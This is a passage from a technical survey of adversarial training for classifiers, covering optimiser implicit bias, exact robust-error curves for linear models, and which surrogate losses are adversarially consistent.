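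They also analysed an adversarial version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates w only when it gets an example wrong. Its loss is max(0, −m), which has no tail at all. If the inputs have length at most 1, each update on an attacked example moves w by at least γ − ε along the maximum-margin direction but adds at most (1 + ε)² to its squared length. After T updates, the length of w is therefore at least T(γ − ε) and at most √T(1 + ε). Both can be true only if

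T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

so the updates must stop, and when they do, every example is at least ε from the boundary. From then on nothing pushes the boundary any further towards γ. An exponential-type loss does keep pushing, though at a fixed budget the extra margin arrives slowly. For someone who needs robustness only at the training budget, the perceptron's guarantee is already enough on separable data.

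### Three budget regimes on four points

When the attack budget exceeds γ, the loss can't be made arbitrarily small on every example at once, and its minimiser is finite. Li and colleagues' dataset is simple enough that the minimiser's direction can be calculated by hand.

At a minimum other than w = 0, the examples' pulls cancel. The weighted average of the four vectors, with each weighted by the slope of the loss at its attacked margin, must equal ε times the unit vector along w. Every weighted average of these vectors has the form (a, 1), and its length has to be ε, so a² + 1 = ε². The minimiser therefore points along

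(√(ε² − 1), 1)

for any convex loss that decreases with the margin. (The negative root is impossible, because a boundary tilted that way would give most weight to the vectors with large first coordinates.) The length of w does depend on the loss. For the exponential loss at ε = 1.05, the minimiser is about (0.50, 1.56).

| ℓ2 budget | Direction of the minimiser | Points it keeps robust | Points the maximum-margin boundary keeps robust | Most that any boundary through the origin can keep |
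|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | (0, 1), approached but never reached | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.05 | (0.32, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.15 | (0.57, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.22 | none, since w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At a budget of 1.05 the maximum-margin boundary is the worst possible choice, because all four points are at distance 1 and the attacker can reach every one. The minimiser is turned 18 degrees away from it, which leaves the point at (−0.5, 1) only 0.80 from the boundary but moves the other three to 1.10 or more. The attacker can then reach only one point, so robust error is as low as it can be at this budget. Every convex decreasing loss gives the same boundary here because of the special layout of the points. In general, the weighted averages of length ε point in many directions, and different losses select different ones.

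The last row has a simple explanation that applies far beyond this dataset. Let φ be a convex loss with slope −s at zero, where s > 0, and let z̄ be the mean of label times input over the training set. A convex function never runs below its tangent, so φ(m) ≥ φ(0) − s·m. The attacker can always lower each score margin by ε‖w‖, which gives

average worst-case loss ≥ φ(0) + s(ε‖w‖ − z̄·w)

Since z̄·w is at most ‖z̄‖·‖w‖, the bracket cannot be negative when ε ≥ ‖z̄‖. No classifier then has a lower worst-case loss than w = 0, which gives every input a score of zero. When ε < ‖z̄‖, a small step from zero along z̄ lowers the loss. The threshold is therefore exactly ‖z̄‖, which is about 1.21 for the four points, where z̄ = (0.6875, 1).

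The slope s cancels from the condition, which depends on no other property of the loss. The exponential, logistic, hinge and square losses therefore all collapse at the same budget. If the two classes are equally common, ‖z̄‖ is half the distance between the class means. Frank's guarantee for two normal distributions, mentioned earlier, also ends at this half-distance.

Robust error gives no reason to stop at w = 0. At a budget of 1.22, the boundary with w along (0.75, 1) is 1.25 and 2.0 from two of the points and keeps both robust. Under a convex loss, this boundary is worse than w = 0 because it raises the loss on the other two points more than it lowers the loss on these two. Under a bounded loss, it can be better. With the shifted sigmoid (τ = 1), the average loss is 0.73 at w = 0 but close to 0.5 for a very large multiple of (0.75, 1). Gradient descent may still miss this boundary, because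 w = 0 remains a local minimum of the sigmoid objective and small weights shrink back to it.

The outcome also depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the threshold is the largest coordinate of z̄, which is 1, and the largest achievable ℓ∞ margin is also 1. There is therefore no middle regime, and a slight increase in the budget past 1 reduces the number of robust points after training from four to zero.

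### When the optimiser favours a different norm

Gradient descent favours boundaries with a large ℓ2 margin, and an ℓ2 attacker's budget is measured in the same norm. When the attacker's budget uses another norm, the two norms can favour different boundaries. For an ℓ∞ budget below the largest achievable ℓ∞ margin, Li and colleagues showed that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin after the attacker has made the worst ℓ∞ change to every example. Equivalently, w minimises a mixture of its ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms while keeping every score margin at 1 or more. The ℓ1 share increases with the budget. They proved only a logarithmic rate, so the 1/√T speed-up does not extend to this case.

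*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to steepest descent, a family of algorithms that differ in the norm used to measure step size. Gradient descent uses ℓ2; coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, uses ℓ1; and sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, uses ℓ∞. In the limit of infinitely small steps on the exponential loss, each algorithm maximises the smallest score margin under attack divided by its own norm of w. Coordinate descent matches an ℓ∞ attacker because the ℓ∞ input margin is the score margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of w.

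Li and colleagues illustrated the compromise with two points, (10, 1) labelled +1 and (−10, −1) labelled −1. The best boundary against an ℓ∞ attacker has w = (1, 0) and a margin of 10. The theorem gives these directions and ℓ∞ margins, of which only the gradient-descent directions at budgets 0 and 0.5 appear in their paper:

| Algorithm | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
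| Coordinate descent | (1, 0), margin 10 | (1, 0), margin 10 | (1, 0), margin 10 |
| Gradient descent | (10, 1), margin 9.18 | (19, 1), margin 9.55 | (1, 0), margin 10 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), margin 5.5 | (1, 1), margin 5.5 | (1, 0), margin 10 |

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that all these algorithms find equally good boundaries for the attacker's norm at the largest budget that still leaves the data separable. The optimiser's bias therefore matters most at intermediate budgets, where the attack is strong enough to make a mismatch between that bias and the attacker's norm harmful, but too weak to determine the boundary.

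Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent and coordinate descent in simulations with linear classifiers. When both the inputs and the true weights had many non-zero entries, the two methods generalised about equally well without an attack. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was more than 20 points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent, a difference they call the price of implicit bias. Coordinate descent had no advantage when the inputs were sparse and the true weights were dense.

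Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the algorithm. One way is to write each weight of the linear classifier as a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋², and run gradient descent on the new parameters. The set of possible classifiers is unchanged, but a small ℓ2 norm in the parameters now means a small ℓ1 norm in the weights, which helps against an ℓ∞ attacker. In the simulations, this version avoided most of the penalty. The proof is weaker than the one for coordinate descent because it shows only that the result of training satisfies the first-order conditions for the best ℓ1 solution.

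### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The theory for deep networks covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network with ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, is homogeneous if it has no bias terms or skip connections. As with linear classifiers, scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network changes the scores but not the boundary.

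In *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, Lyu and Zhu (2022) analysed adversarial training of deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any non-linear step. They proved that the product of these matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution of the original data. For non-linear homogeneous networks trained with infinitely small steps against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, including PGD, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for maximising the margin on the attacked examples.

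This is weaker than the linear result in three ways. First, a solution that meets the first-order conditions may not be the best one, and for some networks it may not even be the best among its neighbours. Second, the theorem assumes that training drives the worst-case loss to zero, so it does not apply when the budget is too large for the network to defend every training example. Third, the theorem concerns the score margin under attack, relative to the length of the weights. A positive margin means that the attack fails on every training example, but for a non-linear network its size does not give the distance to the boundary.

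More recent theorems cover other optimisers, but so far only for training without an attack. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) showed in *Flavors of Margin* that every steepest descent algorithm on a homogeneous network tends towards first-order solutions of a margin problem that measures the weights in the algorithm's own norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended this to two widely used optimisers in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, favours a small ℓ∞ norm of the weights, and Muon favours small spectral norms, which limit how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Their proofs assume a decaying learning rate and weights that converge in direction, and they exclude ordinary ReLU networks, which are not smooth. They also omit the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid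 division by zero. An earlier analysis that kept the constant found the same ℓ2 bias as for gradient descent.

For a linear classifier, a bias towards weights with a small ℓ∞ norm is the wrong bias against an ℓ∞ attacker, as the sign-descent row of the table shows. In experiments on networks, the optimiser also clearly affects robustness, but the linear theory does not reliably predict which optimiser will do better. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to separate handwritten 2s from 7s at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Sign descent and gradient descent both reached 100% on the training set, but sign descent averaged 4.1 points higher in robust test accuracy and avoided robust overfitting. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead was largest with few training images and large budgets.

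Networks in practical use have bias terms, skip connections and normalisation layers, and they train for a finite number of steps on approximate attacks. The linear rates also suggest how far a real run may be from its limit. On four points in two dimensions, the boundary was still 6 degrees from its theoretical limit after 25,000 steps without an attack. No theorem discussed here bounds the distance to the limit for a deep network under attack.

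## Loss and budget when data are few or noisy

A classifier can still do badly on new examples even if every training example is farther from its decision boundary than the attack budget. With 1,000 input dimensions and 500 examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data, even if the labels are random. Robust error on new data then depends on how much the boundary reflects differences between the classes rather than accidents of the sample.

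### Exact error curves for linear classifiers

Two papers derive this error exactly for large problems: Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*. Both consider two classes that follow normal distributions centred at μ and −μ. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, a linear classifier with weights w has robust accuracy

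Φ((μ·w − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂)

at a test budget of ε, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only three properties of w matter: its product with μ, its length and its dual norm.

For a trained classifier, these three numbers vary from sample to sample. But if the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together, with n/d fixed, the randomness averages out and each number approaches a limit. The proofs replace the random data matrix with a pair of random vectors, which reduces training to a min-max problem over a few scalars (eight in Taheri and colleagues' analysis of ℓ∞ attacks).

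This gives the error itself at every budget and sample ratio, whereas most learning theory gives only an upper bound. The method assumes a linear classifier, a convex decreasing loss and normally distributed inputs. It also assumes infinite size, but this matters little because simulations in 200 and 400 dimensions already match the curves closely. Taheri and colleagues found that the curves also fit when each coordinate of the noise is either +1 or −1, and they conjecture that the formulas hold more widely.

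The loss φ enters the equations only through its Moreau envelope:

min over v of (u − v)²/(2κ) + φ(v)

One can read u as the attacked score margin that an example would have if training had left it out, and v as its margin once training includes it. Raising the margin from u to v has a cost that grows with the square of the move. With κ = 1 and u = −3, the hinge loss raises the margin to −2.0, the logistic loss to −2.1 and the exponential loss to −0.8. The exponential loss bends the boundary much further to accommodate one bad example, which is a mistake if that example is only noise. (In a trained classifier κ also depends on the loss, so these numbers show a tendency, not a measured effect.)

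### Where the loss has room to act

When n/d is small, some boundary classifies every training example correctly under any attack within the training budget. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate the critical ratio above which no such boundary exists. This ratio falls as the budget grows. Below it, the logistic and exponential losses lead to the same maximum-margin classifier in the limit. They say the same of the hinge loss, but its gradient becomes zero once every attacked score margin reaches 1, so gradient descent can stop before reaching that classifier. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on the squared length of w fixes this.

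At the other extreme is the collapse to w = 0 at a training budget of ‖z̄‖, where z̄ is again the mean of label times input. If μ has length 1, ‖z̄‖ approaches √(1 + d/n). For ℓ2 attacks, these formulas give the following limits:

| Examples per dimension, n/d | Training data separable under attack up to a budget of | Training collapses to w = 0 at a budget of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.73 |
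| 1 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 4 | not separable at any budget | 1.12 |

The loss can affect the direction of w only between the two limits. At a test budget of 1, the attacker can move each class mean onto the boundary, and even the ideal classifier has a robust accuracy of 50%. The choice between exponential-type losses therefore makes no difference at any training budget up to 1 when there is one example for every two dimensions, but it can matter even without an attack when there are four examples per dimension.

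The losses also agree when the training budget ε is near its upper limit. The tangent inequality that explained the collapse implies that any non-zero minimiser satisfies w·z̄ ≥ ε‖w‖₂, so the cosine of the angle between w and z̄ is at least ε/‖z̄‖. As ε approaches ‖z̄‖, the direction of w therefore approaches that of z̄ for every convex decreasing loss. The resulting classifier just averages the training data and is known as linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

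With two examples per dimension, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 test budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin direction | 72% | 53% |
| Averaging classifier (LDA) | 79% | 62% |
| True mean direction μ | 84% | 69% |

Increasing the training budget from 0.33 to 1.22 moves every convex decreasing loss from the first row to the second. The losses differ only in their results at the budgets in between. Taheri and colleagues calculated these intermediate results only for the hinge loss and found that a larger ℓ2 training budget always reduced both clean and robust error. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that LDA had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, though the difference was usually small. In this model, the choice of loss matters little when the training budget is well chosen.

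More data also makes the choice of loss and budget matter less. Taheri and colleagues proved that, as n/d grows without limit, every ℓ2 training budget between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest achievable robust error for test budgets in the same range.

### Why the attacker's norm changes the answer

For an ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy simplifies to Φ(‖μ‖ cos a − ε), where a is the angle between w and μ. A loss that produces a smaller angle therefore has higher robust accuracy at every test budget, though the training budget might change how the losses rank.

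Under an ℓ∞ attack the ranking can change, because the ℓ1 norm of w also matters. For example, one loss might give a classifier with μ·w/‖w‖₂ = 1.0 and ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ = 0.8√d, and another might give 0.9 and 0.6√d. The first would have higher clean accuracy (84% against 82%), but the second would have higher robust accuracy (62% against 58%) at a test budget of 1/√d, the typical size of a coordinate of μ. It is unknown whether real losses change order in this way. Taheri and colleagues' theorems cover every convex decreasing loss, but they plot curves only for the hinge loss and leave open which loss is best. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi vary the budget, the norm and the sample ratio, but do not rank the losses.

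For ℓ∞ test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9, Taheri and colleagues found that the best training budget was usually larger than the test budget and shrank as the number of examples grew. Too large a training budget raised robust error again. The ℓ∞ version of the tangent inequality may explain this. It requires the average size of the coordinates of z̄, weighted by the sizes of the corresponding weights, to be at least ε. A larger budget therefore pushes the classifier towards the few features with the largest averages. Up to a point this limits what the attacker can do, but too large a budget makes the classifier discard useful features.

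In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's curves, clean accuracy under ℓ∞ training falls with the attack budget while the data remain separable under attack, rises once they are no longer separable, and then falls again. Under ℓ2 training it stays flat and then rises. The comparison with LDA also depends on the norm. Adversarial training overtakes LDA above some ℓ∞ budget, and LDA's robust accuracy against ℓ1 attacks tends to zero as the dimension grows.

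Taheri and colleagues studied a different model, in which the sign of a linear rule determines each label. They found that adversarial training barely changed robust error at a fixed sample ratio, while adding data reduced it substantially.

### When a larger training budget raises robust error

When training examples are few, adversarial training can lead to higher robust error than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for data in which the first coordinate is +r/2 or −r/2, depending on the class, and the other d − 1 coordinates are noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true class stays recognisable. If the number of training examples n is smaller than d − 1, robust error rises steadily with the attack budget used in training, whatever the budget used in testing.

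With so few examples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training set, by some margin γ. The maximum-margin classifier uses both sources of separation, and its weight on the signal stands to its weight on the noise as

(r/2 − ε) : γ

where ε is the training budget. Attacks during training make the signal look less useful but leave the noise untouched, so the classifier relies more on noise. On new data, the noise has nothing to do with the class.

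With r = 12, noise of standard deviation 1, 50 examples and 1,000 dimensions, γ is about 4.4. The ratio is 6 to 4.4 after ordinary training and 1.5 to 4.4 after adversarial training at a budget of 4.5. Against an attacker with the same budget, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training.

This is consistent with the ℓ2 result. On data that stay separable under attack, an ℓ2 attack leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged because it reduces the score margin by an amount that depends only on the length of w. In Clarysse and colleagues' setting, the attack reduces the margin by ε|w₁|, which the classifier can shrink by putting less weight on the signal. They extend the theorem to ℓ1 attacks with a budget below r/2, where the worst change also targets the signal coordinate.

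The theorem covers only the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier, to which training with the logistic loss converges. Because the data are separable, other exponential-type losses have the same limit and the same problem. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that a maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier, such as the one AdaBoost approaches, would also have this problem.

Their image experiments use only cross-entropy. On Waterbirds, which contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images, attacks flipped slightly fewer predictions after adversarial training, but the rise in clean error outweighed this gain. They saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2×2 patch. Searching more thoroughly for the worst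 patch during training made the result worse, and early stopping did not remove the problem in their tests.

### Attacks that leave the true score alone

Clarysse and colleagues' attacker acts only on the signal. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, analyse the opposite case. Their "consistent" attack must leave the score of the true labelling rule unchanged, so it can exploit only the difference between the learned rule and the true one. (Clarysse and colleagues use the same word more loosely, for any attack that preserves the true label.)

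If the true rule has weights w★, the change must be at right angles to w★. An ℓ2 attacker can then flip the prediction for x only if

ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to w★. Without label noise, restricting the attacker in this way is equivalent to multiplying the budget by the sine of the angle between w and w★. At an angle of 30 degrees, a consistent attacker with a budget of 1 does as much damage as an unrestricted one with a budget of 0.5. A classifier that matched the true rule exactly would have nothing for this attacker to exploit.

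With very few examples, w is almost at right angles to w★, so the two kinds of robust error start out equal. Both fall as n/d grows, but the error under consistent attacks falls faster. Under the paper's assumptions, even the best possible estimator leaves some angle between w and w★ at any finite n/d, so consistent attacks never disappear completely. The theory allows any convex decreasing loss. For ℓ2 attacks, the loss affects the error under consistent attacks only through this angle, and the paper does not compare the angles that different losses leave.

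### Regulariser or loss

Penalising the weights can also limit the damage an attack does. The dual norm of w, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks, measures this damage directly. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, tested this penalty using exact error curves for normally distributed inputs and labels from a linear rule. They added λ∑ⱼ|wⱼ|^r to the adversarial loss and tuned λ separately for each case.

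Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) beat the ℓ2 penalty (r = 2) when examples were few and the attack budget was large. Most of the advantage came from correct predictions that the attacker could no longer flip. With as many examples as dimensions, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew. The loss and the penalty enter separate groups of equations in this analysis, so it would be easy to vary one while holding the other fixed, but the paper compares only penalties.

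When data are separable under attack and the penalty is vanishingly small, every exponential-type loss leads to the same classifier, which depends on the norm used in the penalty. A larger penalty keeps the weights finite, so the choice of loss can affect the boundary, as it can if training stops early.

For linear classifiers, the loss matters least when examples are few, labels are clean and regularisation is weak. In that case, the attacker's norm, the training budget and the norm of the penalty deserve attention first. The loss can matter most when the classes overlap or some labels are wrong, there are several examples per dimension, and the training budget is well below the point of collapse. Even then, these five papers don't show how much the loss matters relative to the budget, because none of them varies the loss while holding the data, budget and penalty fixed.

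## When minimising the loss also minimises robust error

With unlimited data and a classifier that can compute any function, training could bring the average worst-case loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Robust error might still stay far above its own minimum, because a classifier can nearly minimise some losses even though an attacker can defeat it on every input. Papers since 2020 have worked out which losses have this flaw and on which data it appears.

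### Calibration and consistency

Suppose that an input has the label +1 with probability η and that the classifier gives it the score a. Without an attack, the expected loss at that input is

C(η, a) = η·φ(a) + (1 − η)·φ(−a)

and C*(η) stands for its lowest value over all scores. For the exponential loss and η = 0.9, the best score is about 1.1 and C*(0.9) is 0.6. The best score is positive, so it predicts the likelier label.

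A loss is calibrated if driving the expected loss at a single input to its minimum always drives the probability of error there to its minimum. It is consistent if, for every distribution, driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the average error to its minimum. When there is no attack and the classifier is unrestricted, the two properties are equivalent, because the score at one input does not constrain the score at another. A convex loss then has both properties exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The exponential, logistic, hinge and square losses all meet this condition.

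Under attack, the score at one point can affect every example within ε of it, so a score that protects one example may expose another. Calibration still concerns one input at a time, together with the region the attacker can reach from it, while adversarial consistency concerns all inputs at once. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration is still necessary for consistency, but the usual proof that it is sufficient no longer works.

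### From linear models to all convex losses

Bao and colleagues began with linear classifiers whose weights have length 1, so that the score is the signed ℓ2 distance from the boundary. An ℓ2 attacker then succeeds whenever the score margin is at most ε. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this class. Where both labels are about equally likely, the expected value of a convex loss is lowest near a score of zero. But a score within ε of zero is the worst outcome for robustness, because the attacker can cause a mistake whichever label is correct. In an illustration with ε = 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of examples within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer mistakes on clean data.

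The 2020 version of the paper defined calibration incorrectly and stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2021. In their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement but kept the negative result on convex losses, with an adjusted proof. They also showed that convex losses can be calibrated under attack if Massart's noise condition holds, meaning that η stays at least some fixed distance from ½ at every input.

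Meunier and colleagues traced some further confusion to earlier papers counting a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels. If a single input is equally likely to have either label and there is no attacker, a convex loss is lowest on average at a score of zero. Under the earlier convention, that score has an error rate of 100%, although 50% is achievable. No convex loss would then be consistent even in ordinary classification, contradicting long-standing results. Meunier and colleagues therefore assign a zero score to one of the two classes.

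With this convention, Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated at any positive attack budget, even if the classifier can be any function. Since calibration is necessary for consistency, no convex loss is adversarially consistent either. Two non-convex losses, the unshifted sigmoid and the ramp that equals one half at zero, are also not calibrated. Shifting either loss to the right makes it calibrated, and they conjectured that the shifted losses are also consistent.

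### The exact condition

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture. They considered continuous, non-negative losses that never rise as the score margin grows and that tend to zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

inf over a of ½[φ(a) + φ(−a)] < φ(0)

The left side is C*(½), the lowest expected loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires that some nonzero score gives a lower expected loss on such an input than a score of zero.

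| Loss | φ(0) | C*(½) | Best score when η = ½ | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | anything from −1 to 1 | no |
| Sigmoid without a shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | anything | no |
| Ramp of width ρ | 1 | 0.5 | ρ or more, in either direction | yes |
| Sigmoid with shift 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | infinite, in either direction | yes |

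No convex loss guarantees that minimising it also minimises robust error, because the average of its values at a and −a is never lower than its value at their midpoint, zero.

To prove that the condition is necessary, Frank and Niles-Weed adapted an example from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius R, so each input is equally likely to belong to either class. An attack budget of 2R lets the attacker move any input to any other point in the ball. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, and no classifier does better.

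Suppose a classifier fₙ gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point a score of −1/n. The attacker can move each example labelled −1 to the centre and keep each example labelled +1 away from it, so robust error is 100% for every n. The worst score margin is only −1/n, so the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n). For the exponential loss this is 2.72 at n = 1, 1.105 at n = 10 and 1.010 at n = 100. As n grows, the loss approaches 1, the lowest value any classifier can reach on these data, while robust error stays at 100%.

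A score of zero everywhere minimises the exponential loss here, and it also minimises robust error if zero counts as −1, so looking at the minimiser alone would not reveal the problem. In ordinary classification, a loss is consistent if all its minimisers have the lowest possible error. This condition is not enough under attack, because classifiers with almost the lowest loss can have the highest possible robust error.

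The ramp and the shifted sigmoid rule out this behaviour because their best scores are not close to zero for any η. On the same data, the ramp loss of fₙ is 1 for every n, twice its minimum of 0.5, so training that brings the ramp loss close to its minimum cannot end at fₙ.

Meunier and colleagues show that the inequality is also necessary for calibration. So for the losses that Frank and Niles-Weed consider, calibration and consistency under attack are equivalent, as long as the classifier can be any function.

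### Data on which convex losses are consistent

No one would train a classifier on the ball example, because its classes are identical. In the 2024 paper on adversarial consistency, published in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025, Frank asked which distributions make convex losses fail.

Whether minimising the loss also minimises robust error depends on the classifiers with the lowest possible robust error, called adversarial Bayes classifiers. There are often several. For example, if the two classes are more than 2ε apart, the boundary can lie anywhere in the gap that is more than ε from both classes. Frank treats two adversarial Bayes classifiers as equivalent if no relabelling of the inputs on which they disagree raises robust error. If all of them are equivalent, the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". Frank proved that, for data with a probability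 density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, restates uniqueness as the condition that, in the data produced by some optimal attack, inputs where both labels are equally likely have zero probability. This links uniqueness to the loss because, at such inputs, a convex loss has its minimum at a score of zero, where an arbitrarily small change in the score can change the predicted class.

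For example, suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line, with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker does the most damage by moving each class towards the other.

| Budget ε | Robust error with the boundary at 0 | Robust error of a constant answer | Are convex losses consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | yes |
| 0.9 | 46% | 50% | yes |
| 1.1 | 54% | 50% | no |

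For budgets below 1, the attacked classes are centred at −1 + ε and 1 − ε. They overlap more than before, but the +1 class is still more likely to the right of zero and the −1 class to the left. The classes are equally likely only at zero, and that single point has probability zero.

When ε ≥ 1, the attacker can shift each class by exactly 1, so that both are centred at zero and an attacked input is equally likely to come from either class. The lowest worst-case value of a convex loss is then φ(0), which a score of zero everywhere achieves. A sequence of scores can approach this minimum while robust error stays at 100%. For example, the nth score function can alternate between 1/n and −1/n on consecutive stretches of length ε. Every input then has both signs within reach, but the loss tends to φ(0) as n grows. The best classifier is also not unique. At a budget of 1.1, "always +1" and "always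 −1" disagree everywhere but are both best, with a robust error of 50%, while a classifier with its boundary at zero has a robust error of 54%.

Frank proved that the limit on the attack budget is half the distance between the means for any two normal distributions with equal variance. If the two classes are equally common, training a linear model at that budget gives w = 0, because the attacker can make the class means coincide.

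The threshold is specific to this example. Frank reports that when the two classes are normally distributed with the same mean but different variances, the best classifier is unique at every budget and convex losses are always consistent. However strong the attack, inputs far enough from the mean still come mostly from the class with the larger variance, so giving every input the same answer is never best.

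A small attack budget does not guarantee a unique best robust classifier either. Frank cites a distribution where the best ordinary classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not, at any positive budget. The best robust classifiers approach the best ordinary one as ε shrinks, but this does not make them unique. Morris and Murray have proved how fast they approach it, according to Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*.

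In the simplest favourable case, the classes are more than 2ε apart. Some classifier then has zero robust error, and every loss that is consistent without an attack remains consistent under attack.

For most other data, nobody knows how to check the condition. In one dimension, Frank could restrict the search to classifiers whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart and solve for those points. This simplification fails in higher dimensions, so we cannot yet use the theorem to determine whether cross-entropy is consistent for a realistic distribution of photographs.

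An earlier preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022), claimed to characterise the consistent losses for all distributions with a density and to bound the resulting robust error. It is sometimes cited as if it had settled the matter, but Frank withdrew it in May 2023 because of an error in the main theorem. The 2023 and 2024 results have not been withdrawn and are the ones to rely on.

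### How closely robust error follows the loss

Even a consistent loss is of little use if it has to come extremely close to its minimum before robust error falls. Frank therefore looked for bounds on excess robust error (the amount by which robust error exceeds its lowest possible value) in terms of the excess worst-case loss.

The main bound assumes that, after an optimal attack, η is at least α away from ½ at almost every attacked input. With α = 0.4, for instance, one label has a probability of at least 90% everywhere. Then

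excess robust error ≤ 2.62 · K · excess worst-case loss, with K = 1/(φ(0) − C*(½ − α))

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. Working out C* for the common losses gives these values of K:

| Loss | α = 0.4 | α = 0.1 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.5 | 49.5 | no bound |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 49.7 | no bound |
| Hinge | 1.25 | 5 | no bound |
| Ramp | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Sigmoid with shift 1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

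For the exponential loss, C*(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). At α = 0.4, η is 0.1 or 0.9, so C* is 0.6 and K is 1/0.4 = 2.5. At α = 0.1, η is 0.4 or 0.6, so C* is about 0.98 and K is about 1/0.0202, or 49.5.

If training brings the logistic loss to within 0.01 of its minimum, excess robust error is at most about 7 percentage points when α = 0.4. When α = 0.1, the bound is 130 points, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100. For small α, K grows like 1/(2α²) for both the exponential and the logistic loss, but only like 1/(2α) for the hinge loss. The bounded losses have a finite K even at α = 0, so their guarantee needs no assumption about noise.

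The ranking within a column matters less than the growth across a row, because multiplying a loss by a constant divides its K by the same constant without changing what training learns. For example, the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms has values of 1.9 and 34, so it appears better than the exponential loss. The bounds may also be loose. Frank leaves open whether they are the best possible, and a separate result for the ramp loss replaces the whole factor, which is 5.2 at α = 0, with 1.

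The condition on α applies to the attacked data. Suppose there are two groups of examples, one at −1 labelled −1 and one at 1 labelled +1, with no label noise. Before the attack, α has its largest possible value, ½. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move both groups to zero, where the two labels are equally likely, and α drops to 0. The guarantee can therefore be poor even with noiseless labels if the budget is large. Frank also describes a favourable case, in which a quarter of the labels are +1 on one stretch of the line and three quarters on another. If the gap between the stretches is at least 2ε, leaving the inputs where they are is an optimal attack, and α stays at ¼. General conditions under which the condition on α still holds after an attack are unknown.

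If some classifier has zero robust error, α is ½ and a simpler bound applies, with a total factor of 1/φ(0). This factor is 1 for the exponential and hinge losses and 1.44 for the logistic loss.

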